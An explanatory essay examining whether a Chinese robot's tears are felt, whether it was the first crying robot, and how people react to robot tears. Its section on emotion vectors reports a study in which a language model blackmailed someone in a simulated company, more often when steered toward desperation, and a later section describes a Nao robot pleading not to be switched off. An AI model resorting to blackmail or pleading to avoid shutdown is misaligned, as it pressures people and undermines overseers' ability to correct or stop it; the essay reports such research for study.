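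But this effect, where it occurs, requires a brain that receives signals from the face and changes in response. If the Yansyn-X2 uses position sensors in its servomotors, they may provide a very limited version of such signals, but the controller needs these only to hold the face still. None of the published accounts mentions the robot's expression changing anything else in its software. James's theory puts the emotion at a different point in the sequence but still requires one.

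Premise 2 is also open to the objection that it would rule out emotional crying in people, since nerve signals cause human tears and a nerve signal isn't an emotion. But in people, those signals are part of a larger process that everyone already accepts as sadness. Anyone who says the same about the robot has to identify the larger process. A stored routine offers no candidate, but a large language model does, and the Yansyn-X2 may or may not contain one.

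### Emotion concepts inside language models

A language model represents each piece of text it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. In 2025 and 2026 several groups looked for emotions among them, and the most detailed study came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "sad" and "desperate". For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories in which a character has that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They recorded the model's activations on the stories and calculated a direction, or vector, for each emotion:

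sad vector = average activations on the sad stories − average activations across all the emotions

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as the fact that they are all stories. The researchers also removed patterns that appear in emotionally neutral text. They could then measure how far the model's activations on any new text pointed in the "sad" direction.

The vectors responded to situations as well as to words. A message from someone whose dog of fourteen years had died that morning activated the "sad" vector, though the message didn't name the emotion. In another test, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol, and the researchers changed only the dose. The "terrified" vector was more active when the user had taken 8,000 milligrams, which is dangerous, than when the user had taken 1,000.

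To test whether the vectors affect the model's behavior, the researchers added them to its activations, a technique called steering. They first had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities and converted its choices into ratings like those used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

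Steering also changed more serious behaviour. In a simulated company where the model could blackmail someone, it did so 22% of the time. Steering it towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised this to 72%, and steering it the other way reduced it to zero.

*Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) also found that emotion directions are consistent across a model's layers, across datasets and across languages, and that steering works even in Hindi, the weakest language in the study. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers pushed a model along a line between joy and anger. Three raters who did not know the direction of the push all noticed the intended change in tone. The method can be crude, however. The text stayed fluent when the model was pushed towards joy but became garbled profanity when it was pushed towards anger.

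Sofroniew and colleagues found that "tears" and "crying" are among the five words whose chance of coming next is raised most by the "sad" vector. If a language model chooses the robot's actions, a visitor's story about a dead dog could activate the model's "sad" vector, which could make the model more likely to choose crying. The tear would then depend partly on an internal representation of sadness, and "software labelled the conversation" would be an incomplete description of the cause. This is a guess about a possible design, but it is the most serious challenge to premise 2.

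### Why these results do not show feeling

The vectors represent emotion concepts, and a system can use the concept of sadness without being sad, just as a cheerful novelist can write a convincing scene of grief. Sofroniew and colleagues also compare the model to an author, and they found that the same vectors respond to the emotions of the user, of a fictional character and of the assistant that the model plays. If an active "sad" vector meant that the model was sad, the model would be sad whenever it read a sad story.

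The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state and did not find one. The vectors mostly follow the emotion relevant to the current phrase. The team trained a separate detector to pick up emotions that a character has but isn't expressing, and it did well on dialogues like those in its training. On ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A model can still use earlier text to recover who was upset, but that is different from staying sad, as a grieving person does through conversations about other things.

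Detecting an emotion in a model's activations does not by itself show that the model has that emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated part of the Anthropic experiment with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers for individual words, based on which other words appear near them in ordinary text. Averaging these over a story picked the right emotion out of twelve between 41% and 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing, and nobody thinks that word vectors have emotions. The comparison used new stories because Anthropic had not released its own. It does not account for the painkiller test, where changing one digit would barely change an average over words, or for the steering results.

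Steering is stronger evidence, because it shows that the representations help to cause the model's behaviour. But a model could resort to blackmail more often either because it felt desperate or because it was writing as a desperate character would. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, and Sofroniew and colleagues state that they did not address subjective experience. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly judges that the best evidence so far concerns emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

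Most steering research has used only text, according to *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), which compares emotion vectors from text with those from images. A robot in an exhibition hall also has to deal with voices, and perhaps faces.

### If an emotion is whatever does the job

The Anthropic researchers call what they found "functional emotions", a term that suggests the main objection to premise 3. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind define a mental state by its causal role, meaning what causes it, how it affects other states and what behaviour it leads to. On this view, fear in a brain and fear in a computer could be the same state in different materials, and anything in a robot that plays the role of sadness is sadness, even if we call it a "label".

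A simple classifier does not play the role that sadness plays in a person. In the example of the dead dog, it detects a loss and triggers a tear, but most of the other effects of sadness are missing. A sad person keeps thinking about the loss, finds jokes less funny and may lose their appetite, whereas the robot can greet the next visitor exactly as before.

A programmer could give the robot some of the effects that sadness has in people. The robot could store a sadness value that fades over ten minutes and meanwhile slows its speech and makes it less likely to smile. Few people would say that this short piece of code had made the robot sad. A functionalist could fairly reply that sadness plays a much richer role in people, but functionalism alone does not specify how much of that role a robot would need in order to be sad.

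In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) propose a more definite standard. They argue that an emotion interprets a situation in a way that depends on context and reorganises processing across several systems at once. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and it lasts longer than a reflex. Their standard does not require a biological body, facial expressions or even conscious feeling. They point out that a crowd under threat can show collective fear, although its members do not share a body.

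They conclude that Claude falls short of this standard. They give it partial credit for interpreting situations but object that its emotion vectors are too consistent, because brain studies have found that the same emotion produces different patterns of activity across people and occasions. They also find no reorganisation, because the model runs the same sequence of calculations whichever emotion it is representing, and the emotion affects the output just as any other part of the context would.

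Their conclusion seems right about what the evidence has established, but parts of the reasoning are weaker. Averaging over 1,200 stories will produce one consistent vector however much the individual cases vary, so the consistency may come partly from the method. A fixed sequence of calculations can still give more weight to some parts of a text than others. Sofroniew and colleagues saw the "unsettled" vector become active while the model checked and rechecked an answer. This resembles a change in how the model was working, but they didn't show that the vector caused the rechecking. An experiment that steered the vector and counted the checks would be a fairer test of what Goldenberg and Gross are asking for.

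A functionalist should accept premise 3 for the Yansyn-X2 if the robot runs a stored routine or a simple classifier. If a language model chooses when the robot cries, the question is less settled, though the evidence so far is against an emotion. Even if the robot had a functional emotion, a functionalist could conclude that its crying was felt only by also holding that playing the right role is all there is to feeling, which Goldenberg and Gross do not claim.

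### If feeling needs a body with something at stake

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio starts with the body. Living things have to keep their temperature, energy, water and much else within certain limits or they die, and this self-regulation is called homeostasis. In Damasio's account, feelings are how an organism experiences the state of its regulation. It feels hunger or pain when regulation is going badly and comfort when it is going well. Things matter to an organism because it can be harmed. Grief is harder to explain this way than hunger, but people depend on each other to survive, and a bereavement takes away someone they depended on.

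As far as anyone has reported, the Yansyn-X2 has nothing comparable at stake. An empty tear reservoir or a flat battery is a problem for the staff rather than for the robot. On this view, premise 3 is plainly true of the robot, and a better language model would not change that, because a model could describe loss perfectly even if it had nothing at stake.

Damasio does not think that this rules out machines for ever. In a 2019 paper on homeostasis and soft robotics, Kingson Man and Damasio proposed building robots that regulate themselves to keep going. Soft materials with sensors throughout would let such a robot register damage and strain across its whole body, and its decisions would affect its own survival. They suggested that this could give a machine something equivalent to feeling. A soft silicone face would not be enough, and even Xiaowei, whose skin detects touch, would need some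 reason to care about what the skin detects.

One difficulty for this view is that even simple devices regulate themselves. A phone that dims its screen when the battery is low is keeping itself going, but nobody thinks it feels tired. A defender can answer that the regulation has to involve the whole system and that the risk has to be real, but this again leaves open how much is enough. Functionalists would add that a body may be unnecessary. The two camps have little to disagree about in a machine that releases a drop from a pump and carries on as before, but they would disagree about a future language model that met every item on Goldenberg and Gross's list without having a body.

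The robot does not need to feel anything to do what its makers apparently want. PCWPlus places it in the field of affective computing, which aims to recognize emotions and respond to them believably. A tear at the right moment in a sad conversation would fully meet that aim, whether or not the robot felt sad.

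## Whether it was the first robot to cry

The Yansyn-X2 was probably not the first robot to shed tears. Gaumard, an American company that makes patient simulators for medical training, launched a robot boy in 2018 that reportedly cried liquid tears, and a toy doll had done so in 1950. Yanxi's robot may still be the first to cry because its software classified a conversation as sad, but the tear it shed in Shanghai followed a direct request.

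### Two versions of the claim

*Yapay zeka gözyaşı dökmeyi başardı!* (2026), an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit of 28 September, gives the broader version. Its summary repeats, without attribution, the claim that the machine is the world's first humanoid robot able to cry. The funding announcement of 8 October gives the narrower version, calling the Yansyn-X2 the first bionic robot in the world able to shed tears in emotional interaction. The article appeared ten days before the announcement, so the claim did not begin there. It could have come from Yanxi, from the conference organiser or from another news outlet.

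A single earlier humanoid that could cry would disprove the broader version of the claim. To disprove the narrower version, that robot would also need realistic skin and a moving face, and it would have to shed tears in an "emotional interaction". That phrase could mean any exchange in which the robot looks sad, including one where someone asks it to cry, or only an exchange in which it responds to something sad that a person has said.

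### Earlier machines that cried

The earliest candidates are dolls such as Tiny Tears, which the American Character Doll Company introduced in 1950. When a child fed the doll water from a bottle and pressed its stomach, drops came out of tiny holes near its eyes. The doll had no motors, sensors or program, so it was not a robot, but it shows that producing visible tears takes little technology.

Yotaro, a robot baby from the University of Tsukuba in Japan, had much more in common with the Yansyn-X2. Graduate students built it to show young people what parenthood is like, according to Reuters' *Robot baby teaches young people the joys of parenthood*. It was attracting coverage by January 2010. The developers' paper, *Baby Robot "YOTARO"*, describes a program that controls the robot's emotions and responds when someone touches its soft, warm face or its stomach, or shakes a rattle. Depending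 on the input, the robot may smile, sneeze, fall asleep, get angry or cry, with matching sounds and limb movements.

Yotaro's tears, however, were images projected from behind onto its translucent face. Cordrey (2010), in *'Yotaro' Interactive Robotic Infant for Parents-In-Training*, described the face as a screen that could show the baby shedding tears. Yotaro did release real liquid from its nose, where a pump pushed out droplets of water at body temperature to imitate a cold. So by 2010 one robot already had most of what it needed to shed liquid tears: a program that controlled when it cried, a face that could show crying and a pump that produced drops.

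Siegel reported on the robotics site Robohub that Smiby, another Japanese robot baby, shows tears as blue lights when someone drops it or rocks it too hard. Chukyo University and the company Togo Seisakusyo designed it to ease loneliness among older people. Lights and projected images do not leak, dry up or need refilling, which may be one reason liquid tears stayed rare in robots.

Pediatric HAL, Gaumard's robot boy, is much harder to rule out as an earlier crying robot. It looks like a five-year-old, and doctors and nurses practise on it. Medical Xpress' *Pediatric robot patient offers new level of realism for doctors in training* (2018) reported that HAL can follow a finger with its eyes, answer questions, cry for its mother, and breathe faster or urinate when "scared". According to Industry Tap, an engineering news site, HAL "cries real tears".

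The evidence that HAL shed liquid is weaker than the evidence that it cried, because it rests on that phrase in a secondary report. It is unclear how the liquid would reach HAL's eyes. But HAL can urinate, so it already holds fluid and can release it on cue, and tears would have been a modest addition. If Industry Tap was wrong, HAL cried with its face and voice but without tears, and Yanxi's claim would be much stronger.

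HAL's crying also has a different trigger. *Pediatric HAL® S2225*, a brochure from the robot's maker, Gaumard, lists "Crying" among the ready-made expressions in the control software, next to "Anger", "Worried" and "Yawning". Instructors can also create their own expressions. An instructor might well choose "Crying" after a trainee said something frightening, but then a person would have judged the conversation and the robot would only have displayed the chosen expression.

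There may be other counterexamples. Some adult patient simulators release fluid at the eyes to imitate a sign of nerve-agent poisoning. Film studios and theme parks also build realistic moving figures, and a workshop that gave one of them tears would have had little reason to announce a breakthrough in robotics. Proving that a machine was the first is hard because it means ruling out all of these.

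### Which version survives

| Version of the claim | Closest earlier machine | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First humanlike figure to shed liquid tears | Tiny Tears, 1950 | False |
| First robot to respond to people by crying, with or without liquid | Yotaro, by January 2010 | False |
| First humanoid robot to shed liquid tears | Pediatric HAL, 2018 | Probably false |
| First to combine liquid tears with a crying expression | Pediatric HAL, 2018 | Probably false |
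| First commercial robot to shed liquid tears | Pediatric HAL, 2018 | Probably false |
| First with a realistic adult face, a sad expression and liquid tears | None known | Possibly true |
| First to shed liquid tears because software judged a conversation to be sad | None known | Possibly true, but not shown in Shanghai |

Counting only robots with a full humanoid body would not help Yanxi's case, because HAL has the whole body of a child. Requiring the robot to walk would rule out the Yansyn-X2 as well.

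The claim to be first is even weaker if only commercial products count. Gaumard sells HAL and has a brochure for it, whereas neither PCWPlus nor مصري gives a price or a release date for the Yansyn-X2. Yanxi builds robots to order, so a customer could perhaps buy one, but HAL would still have come eight years earlier.

If the claim is limited to robots with adult faces, it excludes HAL and may be true. The distinction is small, because the pump, tubing and timing are the same whatever age the face appears to be, and an adult's head leaves slightly more room for them. It matters more to the audience, who may react differently to a weeping adult than to a weeping child.

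The last version in the table describes a real advance. Yotaro responded to touch and a rattle, Smiby responded to rough handling, and HAL has a preset that an instructor can select. None of them is known to have shed a tear because a program followed what someone was saying and judged it sad. Crying in response to sad speech is the strict reading of "emotional interaction" in the funding announcement, and it fits Vătu's summary of what the robot can do.

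The claim that Yanxi's robot was the first to cry unprompted is the version with the least public evidence. The tear in Shanghai could have come from a stored routine, and HAL could probably have done something similar in 2018 with an instructor at the controls, so what Yanxi demonstrated was probably not new. Unprompted crying might be new, but Yanxi has not yet shown the robot doing it.

Yanxi might have a better claim to a first in its hardware. Its thumb-sized microfluidic unit could be new even if robot tears are not, but too little is known about HAL's tear system to compare the two. An invention patent on the unit would be useful evidence, since an examiner has to search for earlier designs before granting one. It would establish only that the unit was new, not that Yanxi was the first robot to cry.

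### Other "firsts" among lifelike robots

Chinese robot companies announced many firsts in 2026, most of which depended on several conditions that each ruled out rivals. If 200 earlier machines could compete for a title and each condition excludes four fifths of those remaining, one condition leaves 40 rivals, two leave 8, and three leave one or two. A company that chooses its conditions after building the robot can nearly always find a description that fits no other machine.

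Moya, a walking robot from the Chinese company DroidUp, debuted in Shanghai in late January. Thu Thao (2026), in *China debuts world’s first biomimetic AI robot with humanlike gait*, reported that DroidUp calls it the first fully biomimetic "embodied intelligent" robot, meaning one that can perceive, reason and act in the physical world. "Biomimetic" means imitating living things, and there is no agreed standard for when a robot is fully biomimetic.

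The same article's headline applies "first" to Moya's gait and humanlike body temperature, which are easier to check. Japan's HRP-4C had a realistic woman's face and walked on two legs in 2009, so Moya's claim to be first depends on its warmth or its AI. Thu Thao took DroidUp's wording from Interesting Engineering, so two newsrooms had repeated the claim and named the company as its source.

In June, UBTech, a robot maker in Shenzhen, opened presales of the U1, a lifelike companion robot. According to Sixth Tone's *China’s Lifelike Emotional Companion Bots Go on Sale*, the company was then calling it the first full-size, "ultra-bionic" humanoid designed for emotional companionship. By the launch on 30 June, UBTech had dropped emotional companionship from the claim and added mass production.

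The headline of UBTECH's launch announcement (2026) called the U1 the first "mass-produced" robot of its kind, but the text described the range as the first "designed for mass production". The second claim is weaker, because a company can design a robot for mass production before building any. Although the range is described as full-size, it also includes a model with only half a torso. The news agency AFP used the more cautious wording and attributed it to UBTech in a report that Deccan Chronicle published as *Chinese Company Rolls Out Hyper-Realistic Humanoid Robots for Companionship* (2026).

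Official and state-run outlets were sometimes less careful about attribution. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Humanoid Robots See Another Upgrade* (2026) stated as fact that Tien Kung 3.0, a general-purpose robot without a humanlike face, was the industry's first full-size humanoid capable of "touch-interactive, high-dynamic whole-body motion control". Hardly anyone could name an earlier rival because it was unclear what would qualify.

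The electronic skin of Xiaowei, the robot whose face moves mostly by tendons, has a similarly long title. 崔 reported that its maker presents it as the world's first commercialisable, integrated, silicone, bionic and "embodied" electronic skin. "Commercialisable" means only that the company could sell it. The skin detects touch with a triboelectric nanogenerator, a device that turns the small electric charges produced by contact into a signal. Wang Zhonglin, a leading researcher on these devices, gave the main scientific talk at the launch. He directs the institute that helped to organise the event, and the company's chief technology officer is a researcher there, so his talk was not clearly an outside endorsement. 崔 names no independent body that compared the skin with earlier ones.

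Two claims from 2025 show how several robots can be first at nearly the same thing. That August, the China Daily advertorial *Taicang's lifelike humanoid robots bring history to life at World Robot Conference* (2025) presented a robot Confucius with 26 degrees of freedom in its face as China's first "fully bionic-skinned" robot. Xiaonuo, which greeted visitors to that year's Shanghai conference, was called a first partly because of its number of degrees of freedom, so the two companies' claims did not conflict.

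The American company Gaumard (2018) also made a qualified claim to be first, introducing HAL as the first paediatric patient simulator to show lifelike emotions "through dynamic facial expressions, movement, and speech". Yotaro had used expressions, movement and sounds to show emotions about eight years earlier, so Gaumard's claim holds only if speech is required or if only patient simulators count.

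The plainest claim of the year came from Xinhua, China's state news agency, which announced on 5 November that its new robot newsreaders, presented at a media summit in Beijing, were the "world's first bionic humanoid robot news anchors" (Xinhua, 2026). The one-sentence announcement offers no evidence, and the agency was reporting on its own product. In 2014, the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro had already presented Kodomoroid, an android with silicone skin and a child's face, which read the news to visitors at a museum in Tokyo. Xinhua could reply that Kodomoroid was a museum exhibit, while its own robots belong to a working news agency. The claim might then hold, but only with another condition that the headline left out.

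## How people respond to a robot's tears

The recorded reactions to the crying robot were mixed. 上海黄浦 described spectators who laughed as they wiped away the tears. Vătu called humanoid robots "even creepier" in a headline, and PCWPlus found it understandable that the demonstration would make many people uncomfortable.

Neither reaction is easy to interpret. Laughter can express amusement, embarrassment or nerves, and a spectator might wipe a robot's cheek to comfort it, to join in a joke or to find out whether the liquid is real. The writers were probably reacting to a video, and may have chosen the word "creepy" because it attracts readers. Still, research on tears and on lifelike robots gives some reason to expect both reactions. One person can have both at once, because wanting to help something is separate from finding it eerie.

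### What tears do between people

Visible tears make people more willing to help the person crying. Zickfeld, van de Ven and colleagues (2021), in *Tears evoke the intention to offer social support*, tested this on 7,007 people in 41 countries. Each participant saw photographs of four people with neutral expressions, two with digitally added tears. A line of text with each described a sad, happy or neutral situation, such as a mother's funeral, a marriage proposal or a salad at a restaurant. Participants then rated, from 0 to 6, how much they agreed with statements such as "I would offer support to this person".

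The average rating was 3.93 for faces with tears and 3.22 for faces without. The effect size was d = 0.49, meaning the gap was about half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much ratings vary. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of a face with tears would be higher than a random rating of one without tears about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if tears made no difference.

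For the first photograph each person saw, the effect was only d = 0.30. It was larger for later photographs because people rated the dry-eyed faces lower, while their ratings of the tearful ones stayed about the same. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how someone would react to a crying robot seen on its own.

Participants saw tearful people as much more helpless and somewhat warmer, and felt closer to them. Perceived helplessness explained more of the participants' increased willingness to help than warmth or closeness did. The participants' own distress explained almost none of that increase, so they apparently wanted to help out of compassion and not to make themselves feel better.

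Tears raised willingness to help most in neutral situations, from 2.91 to 3.72, because people rarely offer support to someone doing something ordinary, such as eating a salad, unless that person is crying. But participants also found these tears inappropriate, rating their appropriateness 2.15 out of 6, compared with 4.54 for tears in sad situations. A robot that cries on request, after a simple question, might likewise move people who think its tears are out of place.

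The effect appeared in every country but was stronger in richer ones. The study measured only what people said they would do, and most laboratories recruited whoever was easiest to reach, often students.

Tears may also influence people partly because they are hard to produce at will. *The honesty behind tears* (Wróbel, Zickfeld and Ciesielski, 2025) examined whether tears make a person seem honest, using the data from the 41 countries and two new experiments with 3,488 people. The effects were weak and depended on the face, the situation and the observer. The paper also cites earlier work in which people seemed less warm and more manipulative when their tears looked fake, even if the tears were real. Spectators at a robotics exhibition know that a machine produced the tear, so one might expect it to have little effect on them.

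### Tears on a robot's face

Experiments with pictures suggest that knowing this does not cancel the effect. *Robots with tears can convey enhanced sadness and elicit support intentions* (Yasuhara and Takehara, 2023) mentions a robot with tear sacs in its eyes that a Japanese university developed in 2021, partly for remote counselling. That robot is another reason to doubt that Yanxi's was the first to cry. Yasuhara and Takehara knew of no earlier research on how people see a robot's tears.

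Researchers took pictures of four real robots designed for social contact and added tears with image-editing software. Fifty Japanese students rated how strongly each robot was experiencing six emotions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average sadness rating was 77 with tears and below 50 without. Fear ratings also rose with tears, and happiness ratings fell.

In a second experiment, 56 students saw the same pictures with one of two short stories. In one, the robot would be dismantled the next day. In the other, its rental period had ended and it was leaving the family it had lived with. The students then rated the same kinds of statements about support that Zickfeld and colleagues had used. Tears increased their willingness to support the robot, with an effect size of d = 1.05.

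This figure is not comparable with the one for human tears, which is about half as large, because the two were calculated differently. Yasuhara and Takehara divided the average change in ratings by how much the change varied between participants, whereas Zickfeld and colleagues compared the change with the spread of the ratings themselves. The first method gives a larger number when people rate both versions of a picture consistently. Every student saw each robot with and without tears, so they could easily have guessed the purpose of the experiment.

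Tears made the robots look far more helpless, but the students' sense of closeness to the robots did more to increase their willingness to help. In the human study, helplessness mattered most. If this difference is real, a robot's tears make people more willing to help mainly by making them feel connected to it, and less by convincing them that it needs something.

Later work by the same researchers supports the main finding. In *Robot tears promote psychological anthropomorphism*, Yasuhara and Takehara (2025) found that tears made robots seem more alive. Tears made robots seem more sociable and more able to act for themselves only when a short story explained the situation. They reported no rise in "disturbance", roughly how creepy or weird a robot seems.

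In *Tears improve the accuracy of conveying sadness in robots*, Yasuhara and Takehara (2026) drew robots with computer graphics so that they could control the expression. A neutral face with a tear looked about as sad as a sad face without one, and a sad face with a tear looked saddest of all. A robot maker could therefore convey a good deal of sadness by pumping tears, without moving the robot's eyebrows or mouth.

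Three papers now support the finding, but all three are by the same two researchers and used still images. None of the four robots in the 2023 experiments had a lifelike silicone face, and participants did not have to decide whether to help a robot.

A separate group, Gračanin, Krahmer and colleagues (2021), got less consistent results with real and artificial human faces in *How weeping influences the perception of facial expressions*. In their first experiment, tears made sadness easier to perceive, but also anger and fear. A second experiment, which showed each face for only a twentieth of a second, did not confirm these results. People may need to see a face for longer before a tear affects how they read it.

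### Whether showing emotion makes a robot more likeable

PCWPlus cites "earlier research", without naming a study, for the claim that people find a robot friendlier, more trustworthy and more human when its face matches the mood of the conversation. Some older experiments had similar results. In their 2023 paper, Yasuhara and Takehara cite work in which emotional expression made robots seem more likeable, more humanlike and closer to the people rating them.

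Newer results are less favorable. *EmoACT* (2025) reports an experiment comparing a basic robot with versions that displayed emotions at different frequencies. People were more inclined to think that the version that did so most often could feel pain, pleasure and joy, but they did not rate it as significantly more likeable, intelligent or safe than the basic one.

Matching the mood can have other benefits. In *Effects of Robot Non-Verbal Behaviors on Human Emotion Recognition in Human–Robot Communication*, people were better at recognising the joy or sadness in a robot's emotional sentences when it gestured in time with them. RIKEN's *An article by Dr. Hsu et al. has been published* (2025) summarises an experiment in which an android copied people's facial expressions. Participants reported more empathy and released oxytocin, a hormone linked to social bonding. However, copying a person's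 expression differs from choosing a suitable one, and a rise in oxytocin does not measure trust. Of the three parts of PCWPlus's claim, "more trustworthy" has the least evidence.

A robot's display of emotion can also affect what people do. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018), Horstmann and colleagues had 85 people, nearly all of them students, spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Nao joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept strictly to the task with others. A voice from a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. In some sessions, Nao immediately said it was scared and pleaded with them to leave it on.

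These are the average times that people took before trying to switch it off:

| Nao's earlier behaviour | No plea | Plea |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly and talkative | 5.1 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| Strictly task-focused | 4.3 seconds | 14.4 seconds |

The times exclude people who never tried to switch Nao off. Some of them explained that they felt sorry for it or that it had said it did not want to be switched off. Most participants did try. A few very long pauses probably account for much of the 14.4-second average, because the times in that group varied greatly.

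The plea made little difference when Nao had been chatty. It may have had more effect after a dry conversation because it came as a surprise. If so, a tear would affect people most if the robot had shown no emotion until then, and much less if it had been expressive all day.

Later research supports the idea that people treat switching off a robot as a social act. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, cite a 2024 experiment in which people with a favourable attitude to robots were more likely to grant a robot's request to stay on. In their own study, 40 students sorted screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm moved as if interested, and then switched the arm off. When all the motors cut out at once, most described the arm as having died. When it folded up slowly first, most said it had gone to sleep. The arm had no face and made no plea, so people can start treating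 a machine as a living thing without seeing a realistic face or tears.

### The uncanny valley

People can feel sympathy for a crying robot and still find it unsettling. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the robots look almost human. In his account, liking then drops sharply and recovers only when the likeness is complete. Mori called this dip the uncanny valley. He also suggested that movement deepens it, so a still figure that looks odd may become disturbing when it moves.

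Mori drew the curve from intuition. In 2016 Maya Mathur and David Reichling published ratings of 80 real robot faces, and people's liking rose, fell and rose again as the faces became more human, as the curve predicts. Other experiments have found no dip, or one that depends on which faces the researchers chose. It is also unclear where a robot with lifelike skin but unnatural eye movements belongs on the curve, because human likeness is not a single quantity.

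Visitors' reactions at exhibitions are mixed too. At a robot developers' conference in China, visitors watched in "fascinated unease" as a disembodied woman's head copied the expressions of a person at a laptop, according to The Standard.

Researchers disagree about why almost-human faces are eerie. One explanation is that their features don't match. In 2007, Jun'ichiro Seyama and Ruth Nagayama found that oversized eyes, which look fine on a doll, made realistic faces unpleasant. A robot's expression can also fail to match what it is doing. People usually look thoughtful when they are thinking, and Hiroshima University reports an experiment in which an android that squinted and furrowed its brow while processing a question seemed less eerie than one with a blank stare.

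Another explanation is that people feel uneasy when they cannot tell whether they are looking at a person or a machine. In a 2015 review, Jari Kätsyri and colleagues found little support for this and considerably more for the idea that mismatched features cause the unease. The Shanghai conference offers an informal counterexample to the first explanation. When a bionic robot stood beside an internet celebrity dressed as a robot, spectators wondered aloud what was real and what was fake, and kept taking photographs, according to 上海黄浦. They seem to have enjoyed the uncertainty, though this again comes from the organiser's own account.

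The psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed in 2012 that people's unease comes from the idea of a machine that can feel. In one of their experiments, people found a computer more unnerving when told it could feel than when told it could plan and act. The computer had no face, so neither mismatched features nor confusion with a human could explain the result.

Each explanation makes its own predictions about a realistic face that weeps:

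| Explanation | Why the tear would be eerie | What should make it less eerie |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched features | The tear is lifelike, but the eyes do not redden and the breathing does not change | Matching the rest of the face, body and voice to the tear |
| Uncertainty between person and machine | The tear makes the robot harder to tell from a person | A clear label or visible machinery |
| Feeling attributed to a machine | The tear makes the robot seem able to suffer | A less convincing tear, or a look at the pump |

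The explanations disagree most about what improving the robot would do. If the problem is mismatch, engineers can solve it, and the finer movements Yanxi hopes to get from bionic muscles would help. If the problem is that people attribute feeling to a machine, better crying would make the robot more disturbing.

The evidence so far does not favour Gray and Wegner's account for machines that look like machines. In Yasuhara and Takehara's 2025 study, tears made robots seem more alive but not more disturbing, and people credited the expressive robot in *EmoACT* with feelings without liking it significantly less. But the uncanny valley concerns faces that are almost human. A visibly mechanical robot that cries may be charming for the same reason that a crying cartoon character is.

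Researchers could test these explanations on a robot like the Yansyn-X2 by showing people the same android with a neutral face and a tear, with a sad face and a tear, and with a sad face, a tear and a catch in its voice. They could tell half of the participants beforehand how the pump works. If people found the robot less eerie as the crying became more complete, mismatch would be the better explanation. If eeriness rose along with people's belief that the robot was suffering, Gray and Wegner's explanation would fit better. Uncertainty about what the robot is should hardly matter in either case, because everyone would know that it was a machine.

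### Living with a robot that cries

The spectators in Shanghai met the robot briefly, among other people, and could walk away, whereas companies that sell lifelike robots for the home intend them for much longer relationships. AFP's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026) describes a robot marketed with the promise that it "will never betray you" and will love its owner unconditionally.

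UBTech's U1, launched in June, costs up to 990,000 yuan (about $137,000), and the company restricts it to adults. According to Global Times' *Chinese tech firm unveils 'robot companion,' sparking debate* (2026), people argued online about whether such companions cure loneliness or threaten human relationships. Nobody can yet answer that question from experience with the U1, because by early December no buyer could have owned one for six months.

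People become attached to simpler robots. Oberlender and Erel describe a study by Kamino and colleagues, who found that robot owners often spoke of repairs as "treatment" and "hospitalization". Some companies update owners during a repair and offer a funeral for the robot if the repair fails. These owners show that attachment can last, but not how common lasting attachment is, since people who have lost interest in a robot are less likely to pay for its repair.

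The best evidence on older people comes from Paro, a robotic baby seal. In a 2017 trial, Wendy Moyle and colleagues assigned 415 people with dementia in Australian care homes to ten weeks of sessions with Paro, sessions with the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, or usual care. Paro improved mood and reduced agitation compared with usual care on some measures, but it did better than the switched-off seal only at keeping people engaged. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from having something soft to hold.

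A crying robot might suit older people in one respect. Yasuhara and Takehara's 2023 paper cites research in which older adults were less sensitive than younger ones to sad faces but recognised sadness just as well when there were tears. They also suggest that a robot in need of care could make older people feel useful. Both ideas are plausible, but the Paro trial did not involve tears or a human face. People with dementia may also forget that the robot is a machine and be worried by tears that amuse visitors at an exhibition.

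A robot's novelty can wear off quickly for children. When Takayuki Kanda and colleagues placed two talking robots in a Japanese primary school for two weeks in the early 2000s, the children crowded around them in the first week and mostly lost interest in the second. A robot with a specific job can do better. In 2018 Brian Scassellati and colleagues reported that 12 autistic children who practised social games with a robot at home for a month became better at sharing attention with adults. The study was small and had no control group, and the robot's task was to teach rather than to seek comfort.

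The most relevant recent evidence on lonely people comes from chatbots. In a 2025 experiment by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day tended to be lonelier and to spend less time with other people. Heavy use may increase loneliness, or lonely people may use chatbots more. A robot with a face and a body might have a stronger effect in either direction.

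None of these studies followed people who lived with a robot that cries, and responses to seeing it cry once are a poor guide to responses after many times. Owners might get used to the tears, as the schoolchildren got used to their robots. They might also become irritated, especially if the software often misclassified ordinary complaints as grief, because people judge tears without a good reason to be inappropriate. Or they might avoid sad subjects so as not to upset the robot, which would be a serious drawback in a machine sold for emotional support.

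A trial could copy the design that Moyle and colleagues used with the seal. Every household would receive the same robot with the same software and sad face, but half the robots would have an empty tear reservoir. Any difference after six months in how lonely people felt, or in how often they saw their friends, would then be due to the tears.

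## Whether a robot's tears deceive, and what the law says

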